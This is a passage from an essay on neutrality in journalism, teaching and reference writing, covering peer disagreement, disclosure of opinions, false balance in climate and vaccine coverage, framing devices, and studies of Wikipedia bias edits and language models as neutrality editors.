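Thomas Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose the studies justify a confidence of 20 percent. The economist at 20 percent has read them correctly and the one at 80 percent has badly misread them, but on the equal weight view both have to move the same distance. In another of Kelly's cases, the evidence justifies 30 percent, and two people misjudge it and arrive at 70 and 90. They meet, settle on 80, and on the equal weight view are now perfectly rational, although they have only averaged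 two mistakes. Kelly thinks they should treat each other's opinions as further evidence and weigh them together with the studies.

This objection has less force for journalists, many of whom can't assess the studies themselves. Kelly agrees that if all you know is that two equally well-informed people disagree, one 80 percent confident of a claim and the other 20 percent, then 50 percent is as reasonable as anything else. A general reporter who has interviewed Dube and Neumark is roughly in that position, whereas a labour economist who has rerun their calculations isn't. But the reporter loses this reason for suspending judgement if expert opinion is lopsided. Elga says that if 99 people you consider your equals at arithmetic independently get a different answer from yours, you should become extremely confident in theirs.

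If this applies to politics, most people would seem to have to give up most of their political convictions. Elga thinks they can keep them, because political opponents rarely count each other as peers. In Elga's example, Ann and Beth disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They have also discussed questions such as whether humans have souls and whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these too. So even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be right about it.

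This explains why partisans feel entitled to ignore each other, but Beth can dismiss Ann on the same grounds. A neutral writer can't use Elga's argument without deciding which of them is right about souls. Christensen would prefer a way of assessing peers that doesn't depend on the matters in dispute, but *What does determining that a disagreement is not a ‘peer disagreement’ mean?* agrees with Elga that no impartial assessment is possible. Thomas Kelly, who rejects the equal weight view, still finds it plausible that most of us are too confident about politics. The safest lesson for a writer seems to be that disagreement is a good reason to be less sure about the minimum wage, but seldom obliges anyone to have no view.

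### Concealing a view or declaring it

A writer who has a view can conceal it, declare it and argue for it, or declare it and still present every side. Teachers face the same choice. The education scholar Thomas E. Kelly, in *Discussing Controversial Issues* (1986), distinguished four positions a teacher can take, and they apply fairly well to writers.

| Position | What the teacher does | A rough equivalent in writing |
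| --- | --- | --- |
| Exclusive neutrality | Keeps controversial issues out of the classroom | An article that gives only undisputed facts |
| Exclusive partiality | Teaches one answer as correct and shuts out its rivals | An article that gives only one side's case |
| Neutral impartiality | Leads a discussion of all sides and keeps quiet about their own view | Sanger's encyclopedia article |
| Committed impartiality | States their own view and leads a fair discussion of all sides | An article that gives both cases, with a note on which side the writer supports |

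T. E. Kelly preferred committed impartiality. Part of the case for it is that pupils see an adult hold a political opinion and accept criticism of it, whereas a teacher who never reveals one may give the impression that good citizens don't have any. This works only if pupils feel free to disagree with the person who marks their essays. *Social Studies Teachers’ Views on Committed Impartiality and Discussion* (2006) reports interviews with twelve teachers in a rural American county. Most preferred to be impartial facilitators, partly because they doubted that a tolerant classroom could be guaranteed. The interviews show what some teachers are comfortable with but provide little evidence of how disclosure affects pupils.

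Sanger is proud of having hidden personal religious views from students. At the end of a philosophy of religion course, Sanger asked the students to guess their teacher's beliefs. About a third thought Sanger believed in God, a third thought Sanger was an atheist, and a third thought Sanger was agnostic. Sanger has since held Wikipedia to the same standard.

Keeping a class guessing for a whole course is impressive, but an even split in the guesses is weak evidence of fairness, as is equal dissatisfaction. The hostile media effect might lead us to expect religious students to take Sanger for an atheist and atheists to take him for a believer. If they did, the guesses could still split evenly. To rule this out, Sanger would have needed to ask the students about their own beliefs too.

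Jay Rosen, who teaches journalism at New York University, thinks that reporters have harmed journalism by hiding their opinions. He calls this the "view from nowhere", a phrase he takes from the title of a book by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. In a passage that John Gruber (2011) quotes, Rosen describes it as "a bid for trust that advertises the viewlessness of the news producer". He argues that reporters place themselves between two extremes and call the position impartial, partly to defend themselves against accusations of bias and partly to claim an authority that they would deny to anyone with a declared position. In PressThink's *What I Think I Know About Journalism* (2011), he says that the profession "went awry" when it adopted this stance. He would rather have journalists tell readers where they are coming from.

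The criticism applies well to the writer who recommended $15 because it lay between $7.25 and $25, and to a reporter who quotes both parties but won't say that one of them has misquoted an official estimate. It is weaker against an article that sets out each side's best evidence and names its sources, because readers can check the evidence without having to trust that the writer has no views. Declaring a view doesn't remove every problem either. Tom Kent notes in his guide for the Online News Association that reporters with a declared point of view often choose stories that confirm it, and readers can't tell from a disclosure which stories they are missing.

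Newsroom rules mostly govern whether staff show their opinions. The Associated Press, for example, tells its employees not to declare their views on contentious public issues in any public forum, including their own social media accounts. Kent advises news organisations to decide whether staff may express personal views online and to publish the policy, and adds that even a point-of-view reporter may not want to back a party or candidate. Such rules can also restrict opinions that have little bearing on a person's work. In March 2023 the BBC took the football presenter Gary Lineker off the air over a tweet about the British government's asylum policy, then reinstated him within days after colleagues refused to work. His opinion was very unlikely to bias the football coverage. The BBC was protecting its reputation for impartiality, which is reasonable but different from keeping its programmes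 impartial.

### What readers do with a declared opinion

Rosen's proposal assumes that readers will make good use of a disclosure, which some experiments give reason to doubt. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had participants estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it at closer range. Some of the advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers knew that the estimators would be told about this incentive, their average suggestion rose from about $20 to about $24. The estimators discounted the advice far too little to offset the increase. The advisers had a financial interest rather than a political opinion, but a writer who declares an opinion might likewise reason that readers have been warned, and feel freer to slant the article.

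Other experiments measured trust. For *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), John Kotcher and colleagues showed more than 1,200 Americans a Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist. The scientist lost no credibility by calling for limits on emissions from coal plants, but lost some by calling for more nuclear power stations. *Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise During COVID-19* (2023), by Floyd Zhang, reports a larger loss of trust. The scientific journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020, and Zhang told a random half of some 4,000 Americans about it. Trump supporters who heard of the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less and were less likely to ask for its articles on Covid vaccines. Biden supporters' trust hardly changed, and Zhang found little sign that the endorsement altered anyone's opinion of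 the candidates.

So a declared opinion can drive away readers who disagree with it without persuading many others, although the coal result shows that this doesn't always happen. None of these experiments tested committed impartiality. A test would give all readers the same balanced article on, say, the minimum wage, but show only some of them a note about the writer's opinion. If the note lowered trust only among readers who disagreed with the opinion, editors would have a practical reason to leave it out, even though the article itself was the same.

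### The Kalven Report

The best-known argument against an institution making an endorsement, as *Nature* did, is the University of Chicago's *Report on the University's Role in Political and Social Action* (1967). It is usually called the Kalven Report, after the law professor Harry Kalven Jr., who led the committee that wrote it during the protests over the Vietnam War. The committee called the university "the home and sponsor of critics" and said that criticism should come from individual professors and students. Its main argument was that a university can't reach a collective position without putting pressure on the members who disagree. It can't settle the matter by majority vote either, the committee argued, because a scholar's freedom to disagree should not depend on being in the majority. The committee recommended a heavy presumption against official opinions on the political issues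 of the day.

The university keeps quiet so that its professors can be as partisan as they like. Newspapers traditionally do the opposite. The editorial page endorses a candidate in the paper's name, while the reporters keep their opinions to themselves. Both arrangements can be defended. The university's silence protects its members' freedom to argue, and the reporters' silence protects readers' confidence in the news pages. Companies that build language models face a related choice about whether their systems should offer opinions.

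The committee said that a university should speak when a political measure threatens its own mission, and that in exceptional cases it may have to consider whether its conduct as a property owner conflicts with "paramount social values". Much of the later criticism concerns these exceptions. When students asked the University of Chicago to sell investments linked to the killing in Darfur, the university declined, citing the report. Kalven's son, the journalist Jamie Kalven, objected that administrators were using the report to end a debate that the committee had meant to leave open. The legal scholar Robert Post argues in *The Kalven Report, Institutional Neutrality, and Academic Freedom* (2023) that neutrality is the wrong idea, because universities constantly judge what is true and what is worth teaching. Post thinks universities should ask only whether a statement serves their mission.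 Other critics say that silence helps whichever side is already stronger.

Post's objection is good, but much of the committee's advice still holds. A biology department has to take a position on evolution to teach biology, but it doesn't have to take one on the minimum wage. The argument about dissent also holds, and it applies to any publisher whose contributors disagree. *Nature*'s editors responded to Zhang's findings by defending endorsements when the occasion demands them, evidently because they thought some elections were worth the loss of trust.

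### Whether a neutral article needs a neutral writer

An undecided writer has one less motive to slant an article and may find it easier to listen to both sides, but may also know less. A campaigner for a $17 minimum wage has usually heard the most awkward objections many times, while a newcomer may not know they exist. Having no opinion can therefore help, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for writing a neutral article.

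A verdict inside an article breaks Sanger's rule that the text take no position. But suppose an editor adds a line under a balanced article saying that its writer supports the $17 bill. The article now fails Sanger's test because readers can tell which side the writer is on, although its text hasn't changed. It makes more sense to say that the article is as neutral as before and that some readers will now trust it less. That is probably reason enough for an encyclopedia to leave the line out, since its readers come from every side and can't question the author. Teachers have a better case for telling pupils their opinion, because they see the same pupils every week and can answer their objections.

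## Which viewpoints to include and how much space to give them

A writer can't include every view of a disputed question, so an instruction to present "all relevant viewpoints" gives little guidance on its own. The writer also needs a reference group, meaning the people or publications whose disagreements the article will report, and a rule for dividing the space among their views.

### Whose disagreements count

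An article on the minimum wage could give views space according to how common they are among the public, economists, members of Congress or published sources. If it goes by Congress, it will mostly cover proposals for $15, $17 and $25 an hour. If it goes by economists, it will say more about jobs and may not mention $17 at all. If it goes by the whole world, it will have to cover Denmark and Sweden, which have no legal minimum because unions and employers set the lowest wages by agreement. An article could be completely fair to both American parties without mentioning that arrangement.

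Sanger accepts that neutrality is relative in this way. He gives the example of a *New York Times* article that treats Republicans and Democrats even-handedly on gun control. The article looks extremely biased to a Briton who finds the very idea of "gun rights" ridiculous, and Sanger says the Briton is right. He still thinks it would be too much to ask writers to allow for every view on earth. This seems reasonable as long as readers know which group the writer chose, and a title such as "The minimum wage in the United States" is usually enough for that. Choosing between groups within one country is harder because experts and the public can hold very different views.

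### A thousand words on measles vaccination

Sanger compares the 9 percent of Americans who thought the measles vaccine unsafe with a guess that fewer than 1 percent of doctors and medical researchers agreed. Three rules would divide a 1,000-word article as follows.

| Rule | Words for the sceptics | Words for the other side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal space for each side | 500 | 500 |
| In proportion to the public | 90 | 910 |
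| In proportion to doctors and researchers | Fewer than 10 | More than 990 |

Ninety words are enough for the sceptics' main claim and perhaps one reason. If the writer divides the space according to doctors' views, there is room only for "A few doctors think the measles vaccine is unsafe", which leaves out the sceptics' strongest case.

Equal division depends on how the writer counts the sides. Suppose some critics of vaccination think the vaccine is dangerous, some think it is unnecessary, and some think it is safe but object to compulsion. In a 1,000-word article, counting them as three sides rather than one gives them 750 words instead of 500. Proportional division avoids this, since a 9 percent group that splits into three still gets 90 words in all. But the writer then has to decide whose allowance covers the reply to a sceptic's claim. Explaining why the evidence is against "The vaccine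 causes autism" takes many more words than the four in the claim.

Sanger thinks the division of space should depend on the type of text. For science news, he applies neutrality to the whole news service rather than to each article. A report on a new study need not give every rival theory equal space, and the service might cover major studies on each side in proportion to how often they appear in major journals. For an article that introduces a policy debate, he wants each side to get roughly equal space, even if one side has few supporters. He argues that such an article is meant to help readers reach their own conclusions, and that giving the majority more space would suggest it is right.

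The rule for science news is hard to reconcile with Sanger's remark, earlier in the same essay, that a publication isn't neutral if it favours one side because more researchers support it, because major journals will tend to carry more studies on the side with more researchers. A bigger problem for the argument for equal space is that if readers treat space as a clue, they will treat equal space as one too, and may conclude that doctors are evenly divided.

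A writer can avoid much of the difficulty by separating the factual question from the policy question. Doctors and researchers are best placed to judge whether the measles vaccine is safe, and nearly all of them agree that it is, so their agreement should decide how much space each view of its safety gets. Whether a school may turn away unvaccinated children also depends on how much parents' wishes should count, and doctors have no special authority on that. An article on compulsory vaccination can therefore give both sides of the policy argument equal space without devoting 500 words to the claim that the vaccine is dangerous.

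### Tests for an open question

A writer who divides an article this way has to know which questions are open, meaning that a fair account must present more than one answer. Disagreement alone doesn't make a question open, since some people think the Earth is flat.

Wikipedia gives each viewpoint space in proportion to its standing in reliable published sources, not among the public or the encyclopedia's own editors. It calls this due weight. In 2003, co-founder Jimmy Wales offered a rule of thumb that a majority view should be easy to find in standard reference works, and a significant minority view should have prominent adherents whom the writer can name. He wrote that a view held by an extremely small minority doesn't belong in the encyclopedia, even if it is true and provable, except perhaps in an article about that view. This makes sense for volunteers who can't check proofs, but it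 means that Wikipedia will be late to accept a correct discovery.

In his later essay on Wikipedia's policy, Sanger objects that people with different worldviews disagree about which sources are reliable, so an encyclopedia that settles this in advance has already taken sides. For example, he says that for the first few years of Covid-19, Wikipedia's editors either left out the theory that the virus leaked from a laboratory or labelled it a conspiracy theory, although scientists were seriously discussing it by 2021. Sanger is right that the choice of sources comes first, but he has to make a similar choice himself, since he agrees that no encyclopedia can represent every crank. He also complains that Wikipedia ignores how common a view is in the general population. Considering this more would help with articles on religion and politics, but a view's popularity is a poor guide to where a virus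 came from.

The philosopher Michael Hand defends a different test for teachers, the epistemic criterion, which he takes from Robert Dearden. Teachers should present an answer as correct if the evidence and arguments for it are decisive, and should not steer pupils toward any answer if more than one is rationally defensible. Hand (2018), in *Moral education and indoctrination*, says that people can reasonably disagree when the evidence has more than one plausible interpretation. Because the evidence alone can't settle such a question, he argues, a teacher who wants to settle it for a pupil has to use pressure or manipulation. But he regards the moral rules against killing, stealing and lying as justified, because without them people would keep coming into conflict and failing to cooperate.

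Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, finds two gaps in Hand's case. Hand worries that if a teacher stays neutral on a settled question, pupils will stop treating evidence as decisive, but pupils who get a maths problem without the answer don't conclude that it has no answer. A teacher can also persuade people of a contestable belief without manipulating them, since evidence can make a belief reasonable without making its denial unreasonable. Tillson keeps the criterion only for "momentous" propositions, on which it matters a great deal whether people are correctly informed, such as that smoking greatly increases the risk of cancer. This narrower version suits reference works well, because a writer who set out two cases on smoking and left the verdict to readers would be withholding something they urgently need to know.

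The political criterion is based on values rather than evidence. It treats a question as open if citizens who accept the basic rights and liberties of a liberal state can still disagree about it. Hand thinks this confuses teaching with coercion. According to Aldridge's account of Hand's argument in *Reading Task* (2026), a state shouldn't force people to eat healthily, but its schools can teach that they should. Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, argues that limiting schools to what politically reasonable citizens can accept either has absurd consequences or undermines itself in trying to avoid them.

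In *The Uncensored War* (1986), a book about coverage of the Vietnam War, the press scholar Daniel Hallin drew a diagram to describe, not recommend, how journalists treat different views. Rosen (2009) explains that it consists of a small circle inside a larger one. The inner circle is the sphere of consensus, where journalists assume that everyone agrees. The ring around it is the sphere of legitimate controversy, where they report both sides. Everything outside is the sphere of deviance, which they feel free to ignore.

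A factual dispute and a moral one show how far these tests diverge.

| Test | Are humans warming the climate? | Are homosexual acts morally wrong? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Due weight | State it as a fact, because reliable sources agree | Report the main views and say who holds them |
| Epistemic criterion | Settled: yes | Settled, according to Hand: no |
| Political criterion | Unclear, because liberal values say nothing about the atmosphere | Disputed: liberal values rule out punishment, but perhaps not private disapproval |
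| Hallin's spheres | Controversy in many American news articles of the 1990s, closer to consensus now | Depends on the country and the decade |

In *Should we teach homosexuality as a controversial issue* (2007), Hand examined three arguments that homosexual acts are wrong, judged that none was rationally defensible, and concluded that teachers should encourage pupils to think such acts morally acceptable. His reasoning may be correct, but a writer who uses this test has to do the moral philosophy before starting the article, and other philosophers do it differently. In *The Epistemic Criterion* (2014), Trevor Cooling accuses Hand of overestimating how decisive reason is. Hand still defends the criterion in *Revisited* (2026).

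Relying on agreement to decide which views to include is risky because agreement can change. Wayne Journell, writing for teachers in Kappan, borrows an example from the education scholar Diana Hess. When President Franklin Roosevelt ordered the imprisonment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War, most Americans agreed with the order and the Supreme Court upheld it. People later reopened the question, and by 1988 the opposite view had become settled, with official apologies and payments to survivors. A journalist who reported only the consensus in 1943 would have left out the view that nearly everyone now accepts.

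Journell allows the test to vary with the subject. A science teacher may treat human-caused climate change as settled, while a civics teacher may treat it as open because legislators still debate it, as long as pupils examine the quality of the evidence. Sætra (2019) argues in *Teaching Controversial Issues* that the whole debate over criteria rests on false assumptions.

In a reference article, it seems best to apply the epistemic criterion to factual claims, using expert sources in place of the writer's own judgement, and to apply due weight to moral claims. The teachers Hand discusses have some responsibility for how children turn out, which may justify guiding children to a moral conclusion. An encyclopedia writer has no such responsibility for adult readers, and can tell them who thinks what and why.

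### False balance in climate coverage

The best-known evidence of false balance comes from *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004). The researchers found 3,543 news articles on global warming published from 1988 to 2002 in four leading American newspapers, including *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*, and read a sample of 636. Of these, 340 dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming. The researchers compared those articles with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

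About 53 percent of the 340 articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that nature alone could explain it. Another 35 percent reported both views but emphasised the human contribution, which Boykoff and Boykoff thought closest to the science. About 6 percent emphasised doubts about the human contribution, and another 6 percent presented only that contribution. Most coverage in 1988 and 1989 had emphasised the human contribution. Balanced articles became the most common from 1990, as a small group of sceptics became prominent and politicians began to cite these sceptics.

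A rule of equal attention is easy to exploit, since a small group can get half the coverage by supplying one quotable scientist. Boykoff and Boykoff describe a draft plan by oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy groups that reached the press in 1998. The planners wanted to recruit sympathetic scientists, train them in public relations, and judge the plan's success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

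The 53 percent figure needs careful interpretation because the scientific evidence grew stronger during those years. The IPCC first reported a "discernible" human influence in its second assessment, published in 1996, so a balanced article from 1991 is easier to defend than one from 2001.

Boykoff and Boykoff also examined 367 articles on what to do about the warming, and counted 78 percent as balanced between voluntary, cautious steps and urgent, mandatory ones. They treated this as bias too, arguing that scientists generally agreed that mandatory action was necessary. Inkstain's blog post *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepts the finding about the science but objects that what governments ought to do is a separate question. The objection is a good one, because physics can show that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but a mandatory limit on emissions also depends on how much people today should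 pay to protect people later. CEI, a think tank that Boykoff and Boykoff had named as an industry lobby group, accused them in *Journalistic Balancing Act?* of making a case for censorship.

False balance on the cause of climate change later became much less common, so the 2004 figures do not describe newspapers today. In *Flogging a Dead Norm?* (2007), Maxwell Boykoff found that American newspapers still diverged from the scientific consensus in 2003 and 2004 but less so in the next two years, and that British newspapers showed no major divergence. Lucy McAllister and colleagues examined almost 5,000 articles from five English-speaking countries between 2005 and 2019 for *Balance as Bias, Resolute on the Retreat?* (2021). About 90 percent accurately represented the human contribution to climate change, though several conservative newspapers did worse than the rest.

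### What balanced coverage does to readers

Counting articles can't show that readers were misled. Inkstain's *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) cites surveys in which most Americans already accepted that greenhouse gases were changing the climate, despite the balanced coverage.

For *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (2013), Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke randomly assigned 327 people to read a news article that presented claims both for and against a link between vaccines and autism, an article that presented only one side, or an article on another topic. People who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided. Their belief that experts were divided seemed to explain much of their lost certainty.

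Quoting one expert on each side can make experts seem more divided, even when readers know how many take each side. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), Derek Koehler showed all participants a complete count of the experts on a panel who supported or opposed various claims. Some also read comments from one expert on each side. They perceived less agreement among the experts than those who saw only the counts, and distinguished less clearly between claims that nearly all the experts accepted and claims that divided them. They were also less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy.

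One defence of Sanger's reliability argument is that readers of a neutral article can follow the experts once they know how many are on each side. Koehler's result weakens this defence, because readers who know the numbers may still think the experts are more evenly split than they are after reading a quotation from each side. The count probably helps, so a writer should keep it, but should avoid quoting one person from each side when the sides are very unequal. The article could quote someone from the majority and explain in a sentence why the dissenters disagree.

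The BBC Trust, which then oversaw the BBC, reached a similar view in its 2011 review of science coverage. The geneticist Steve Jones, who wrote the main report, praised much of the BBC's work but thought that its journalists applied their duty of impartiality too rigidly, so that marginal opinions appeared alongside well-established facts. He imagined a programme in which a mathematician says that two plus two is four, an activist insists on five, and the presenter concludes that the answer is about 4.5 but the debate goes on. The review asked programme makers to show the audience how much credibility each view had, but not to exclude critics of science.

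### Sanger's objection to the charge

Sanger thinks journalists can use the phrase "false balance" as cover for partisanship. When a debate is legitimate, a reporter who refuses to cover one side may simply dislike that side. Sanger therefore says journalists should give readers an argument each time they cite false balance as a reason to take a side.

This is a fair demand, and the climate studies show how to meet it. A journalist has to identify an exact claim and show that the evidence strongly favors one side. The claim that humans are warming the planet meets this standard, but the claim that governments should tax carbon doesn't, because it also depends on what people value. Nor could an editor cite false balance as a reason to leave Neumark's research out of an article on the minimum wage, since economists still disagree about its effect on jobs.

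Sanger asks only writers who depart from balance to justify their choice. But Dixon and Clarke's experiment suggests that balance can mislead readers too, so a writer who gives equal space to the claim that vaccines cause autism should also give readers a reason for doing so.

### Repugnant views

Sanger denies that writers leave vile views out of neutral articles because they are vile. An encyclopedia's list of hobbies omits shoplifting, he says, because people don't usually class it as one. A news report on crime figures omits the attitudes of child molesters because they are irrelevant to its readers' concerns, but a criminology textbook has to explain them. Histories of the Second World War can ignore Holocaust denial because it is an extreme minority view, but an article on modern German politics may need to describe it accurately and even sympathetically.

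If 30 percent of a country came to deny the Holocaust, Sanger's reason for leaving denial out of its history books, that few people believe it, would be much weaker. Yet historians would have no more reason to treat denial as a serious possibility, because the documents and testimony would be the same. This supports Sanger in one respect, since historians would be rejecting denial because of the evidence and not because it is repugnant. But it also means that rarity wasn't the main reason for excluding it.

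A moral view is a better test, because evidence can't refute it in the same way. In 1850 many American voters and members of Congress defended slavery. On Sanger's account, a neutral encyclopedia of the time should have given their best arguments about as much space as the abolitionists'. Sanger might accept this, and historians today need to know those arguments. But about 3.2 million enslaved people lived in the United States, and a writer who left them out of the reference group would have made a moral choice before counting any opinions.

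Relevance also doesn't explain how editors handle some views that are plainly relevant. In 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Before the expected trial, the country's main news organisations agreed to limit their coverage of statements that championed white supremacist or terrorist ideology. The gunman's beliefs were essential to understanding the crime, but the editors were worried about spreading them. A news report can name such beliefs and explain how they led to the killings. But Sanger's definition requires editors to present them "as sympathetically as possible", and an editor who declines to do so is making a moral judgement.

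## How wording, order and omission favour a side

An article on the minimum wage can favour one side even if it gives each side 500 words and quotes economists of equal standing. It can do this through framing, which means favouring an interpretation through word choice, emphasis, order or omission, without stating an opinion. Writers often do it by accident, because the words their own side uses seem ordinary to them.

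### Seven devices

A loaded name is the easiest device to spot. A supporter may call a $17 minimum wage "a living wage", while an opponent may call it "a government wage mandate". The first name implies that $17 is enough to live on, and the second emphasises compulsion. If no name suits both sides, a writer can describe the policy instead, as "a legal minimum of $17 an hour".

The verb that introduces a source's view can also favour a side. "Dube noted that employment hardly changed" implies that Dube is right, "Dube claimed that employment hardly changed" hints that he isn't, and "Dube said" does neither. If an article uses "noted" for Dube and "claimed" for Neumark throughout, it favours Dube, even if each economist gets the same number of words.

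A presupposition is a claim that a sentence takes for granted. "Why do minimum wages destroy jobs?" presupposes that they do, while "Do minimum wages destroy jobs?" leaves that open. Presuppositions are easy to miss because they usually remain when the sentence is denied. "Congress realises that minimum wages destroy jobs" and "Congress doesn't realise that minimum wages destroy jobs" both presuppose the job losses. A writer can therefore check a sentence for presuppositions by negating it and seeing which claims remain.

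The order of claims can favour a side even when the words stay the same. "Supporters expect higher pay, but opponents expect job losses" leaves the reader thinking about jobs, because the claim after "but" sounds like an answer to the claim before it. Reversing the claims leaves the reader thinking about pay. One side has to come last, so in a long article the writer can end different sections with different sides.

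Writers can also favour one side by qualifying only the other side's claims. One article might say "Dube found little change in employment, while Neumark's disputed estimates suggest some losses", and another "Neumark found job losses, while Dube's disputed estimates suggest little change". Economists dispute both sets of estimates, so neither sentence is false. A writer should still sound less sure of a claim with weaker evidence, but should be able to give a reason for the doubt and apply the same standard to both sides.

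The passive voice can hide who did something. "Restaurants cut 500 jobs after the rise" presents the restaurants as responsible. "After the rise, 500 jobs were cut" names nobody, so a reader looking for a cause will probably settle on the rise.

Finally, a writer can favour a side by leaving out facts. "A $17 minimum would lift 400,000 people out of poverty" and "A $17 minimum would leave 700,000 more people without jobs" are both mildly worded, and both come from the CBO estimate that each party quoted selectively. If an article includes only one of them, rewording it won't correct the omission.

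### What attribution can and can't do

Writers normally deal with an opinion by saying whose it is. "The $7.25 minimum is a disgrace" takes a side, but "The union's president calls the $7.25 minimum a disgrace" reports a fact that an employer could accept. Readers can also check whether the president said it and allow for the union's interest in higher wages.

But attribution does not make the selection of opinions fair. A writer who quotes three economists in favour of a rise and one against can attribute every word correctly and still make the profession look more one-sided than it is. Descriptions of the sources can also favour a side. If an article calls one economist "a professor" and mentions that business groups fund the other, it should also mention who funds the first.

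Attributing a claim can mislead readers when the claim isn't in dispute. "According to some doctors, the measles vaccine is safe" makes a well-established fact sound like the opinion of a faction. The writer should state such a fact directly. Vague attributions such as "critics say" and "many people think" are also a problem, because readers can't tell who holds the view or how many people share it.

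### What Wikipedia's editors changed

Much of what researchers know about biased wording comes from studying how editors remove it. For *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language* (2013), Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky collected 7,464 Wikipedia articles whose neutrality editors had disputed, along with their earlier versions. They kept only changes of five words or fewer that an editor had explained by mentioning "POV" (point of view) or "NPOV" (neutral point of view), which left 16,819 edits made to remove bias.

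The researchers classified a sample of 100 edits and found two kinds of bias. Fifty-seven edits involved framing bias, in which a word praises, condemns or belongs to one side of a dispute. For example, one editor changed "Israeli forces liberated the eastern half of Jerusalem" to "captured", and another replaced "pro-life" with "anti-abortion". (Framing in general is broader and includes order and omission.) The other 43 involved epistemological bias, in which the wording makes a claim seem more or less certain than it should. One editor changed "revealed" to "indicated" in a sentence about research on a meditation technique, because "revealed" presupposes that the technique works. Another changed "claimed" to "stated", which removed a hint of doubt.

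Epistemological bias is hard to find with a list of forbidden words, because the same word can be right in one sentence and wrong in another. "Realised" is fine in "Galileo realised that the Earth moves around the Sun", since nobody seriously disputes that claim, but not in "Dube realised that minimum wages don't reduce employment", which is disputed. An editor has to know which claims are in dispute and can't tell from the grammar.

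Recasens and colleagues then trained a statistical model to find the biased word in a sentence. It used each word and its neighbours, along with clues such as whether the word expressed doubt or praise and how often editors had changed it before. They tested the model on 230 new sentences, each with a single word that an editor had changed. The model ranked that word first in 34 percent of the sentences and among its top three in 59 percent. Picking words at random found it about 2 percent of the time, and using Wikipedia's own list of words to avoid found it 10 percent of the time.

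People did hardly better than the model. Ten online workers examined each sentence, and individually they found the word the editor had changed 30 percent of the time. Their most popular answer was correct for 37 percent of the sentences. In "Some Christians eschew orthodox theology", both the workers and the model chose "eschew", but the editor had changed "orthodox", which can imply that Christians with other beliefs are wrong.

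These scores may understate how well people recognise bias, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched one editor's change, and another editor might have changed something else. The sample also can't be used to estimate how often articles mislead by omission, since it included only short changes to existing text. Still, the results suggest that a writer shouldn't rely on a quick reread to catch biased words, especially in an unfamiliar subject.

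### Language models as neutrality editors

*Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could apply Wikipedia's neutrality rules. ChatGPT 3.5, Mistral Medium and GPT-4 labelled each of 300 passages biased or neutral. The passages came from a collection of 180,000 pairs, biased and corrected, that Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues drew from Wikipedia's edits for *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (2019). The models were right 58 percent of the time on average and about 64 percent at best, when guessing would have given 50 percent. Showing them Wikipedia's rules made no significant difference. ChatGPT 3.5 called too many passages biased, and Mistral Medium too few.

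The models relied heavily on conspicuous words. One passage reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. GPT-4 labelled this an opinion stated as fact, although the passage attributed the word to the advertisement.

GPT-4 did better when asked to rewrite passages that an editor had already marked as biased. It removed 79 percent of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but only 37 percent of its removals matched theirs. Leaving aside common words such as "the", it changed about 14 words per passage, while the editors changed about 4. The editors mostly deleted words, whereas GPT-4 added more than it deleted. In one sentence, an editor removed only "unfortunately", while GPT-4 rewrote much of the rest. When told to change only what was necessary, GPT-4 made fewer extra changes but missed more of the words that the editors had removed.

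GPT-4 was not always wrong when its edits differed from the editors'. An editor had changed a statement that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" many conditions to say that it "treats" them, which is a stronger endorsement. One of GPT-4's versions said "claims to treat", which casts doubt that seems justified in this case. But in another case, GPT-4 replaced the word "noted" before a photographer's name with a longer phrase of praise.

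Ashkinaze and colleagues also asked 147 Americans to compare the rewrites without knowing who had written them. They judged GPT-4's version more neutral than the editor's about 70 percent of the time and more fluent 61 percent of the time. GPT-4 had also tidied grammar and style, so its smoother prose may partly explain why they judged it more neutral. Wikipedia's editors, who might have minded the extra changes more, didn't take part.

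Those models date from early 2024 or before, and newer systems do much better on related tasks. *MABPD* (Joshi, Dhyani and colleagues, 2026) had three copies of one model examine a sentence for loaded language, weak evidence and framing, and then debate whether it was biased. A copy's vote that the sentence was biased counted only if it quoted the words responsible. The system agreed with experts on about 85 percent of 4,121 news sentences, compared with 71 percent for a single copy. *BAIT* (2026) asked six recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, to identify features of news articles that might trigger readers' cognitive biases. After seeing ten examples, the models scored between 0.64 and 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards correct identifications and penalises false alarms. Two human annotators scored 0.75 when their answers were compared with each other. Neither test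 used Wikipedia's edits, so the results can't show exactly how much models have improved at applying Wikipedia's rules.

The system of Joshi and colleagues still tended to flag factual reports of partisan events, even when the reporter's own wording was neutral. *Does Welsh media need a review?* (2026), a study of a Welsh news site, faced the same problem. In "Plaid criticised the devastating policy", for example, the party Plaid Cymru is the source of the harsh word, not its target. A simpler program couldn't reliably tell source from target, so the study used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

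Tools that remove bias may also edit too much. *UnBias-Plus* (2026), which describes a tool that marks biased phrases and suggests replacements, reports a trade-off between reducing bias and editing precisely. Wikipedia editors interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) complained that text from language models was often too positive or promotional.

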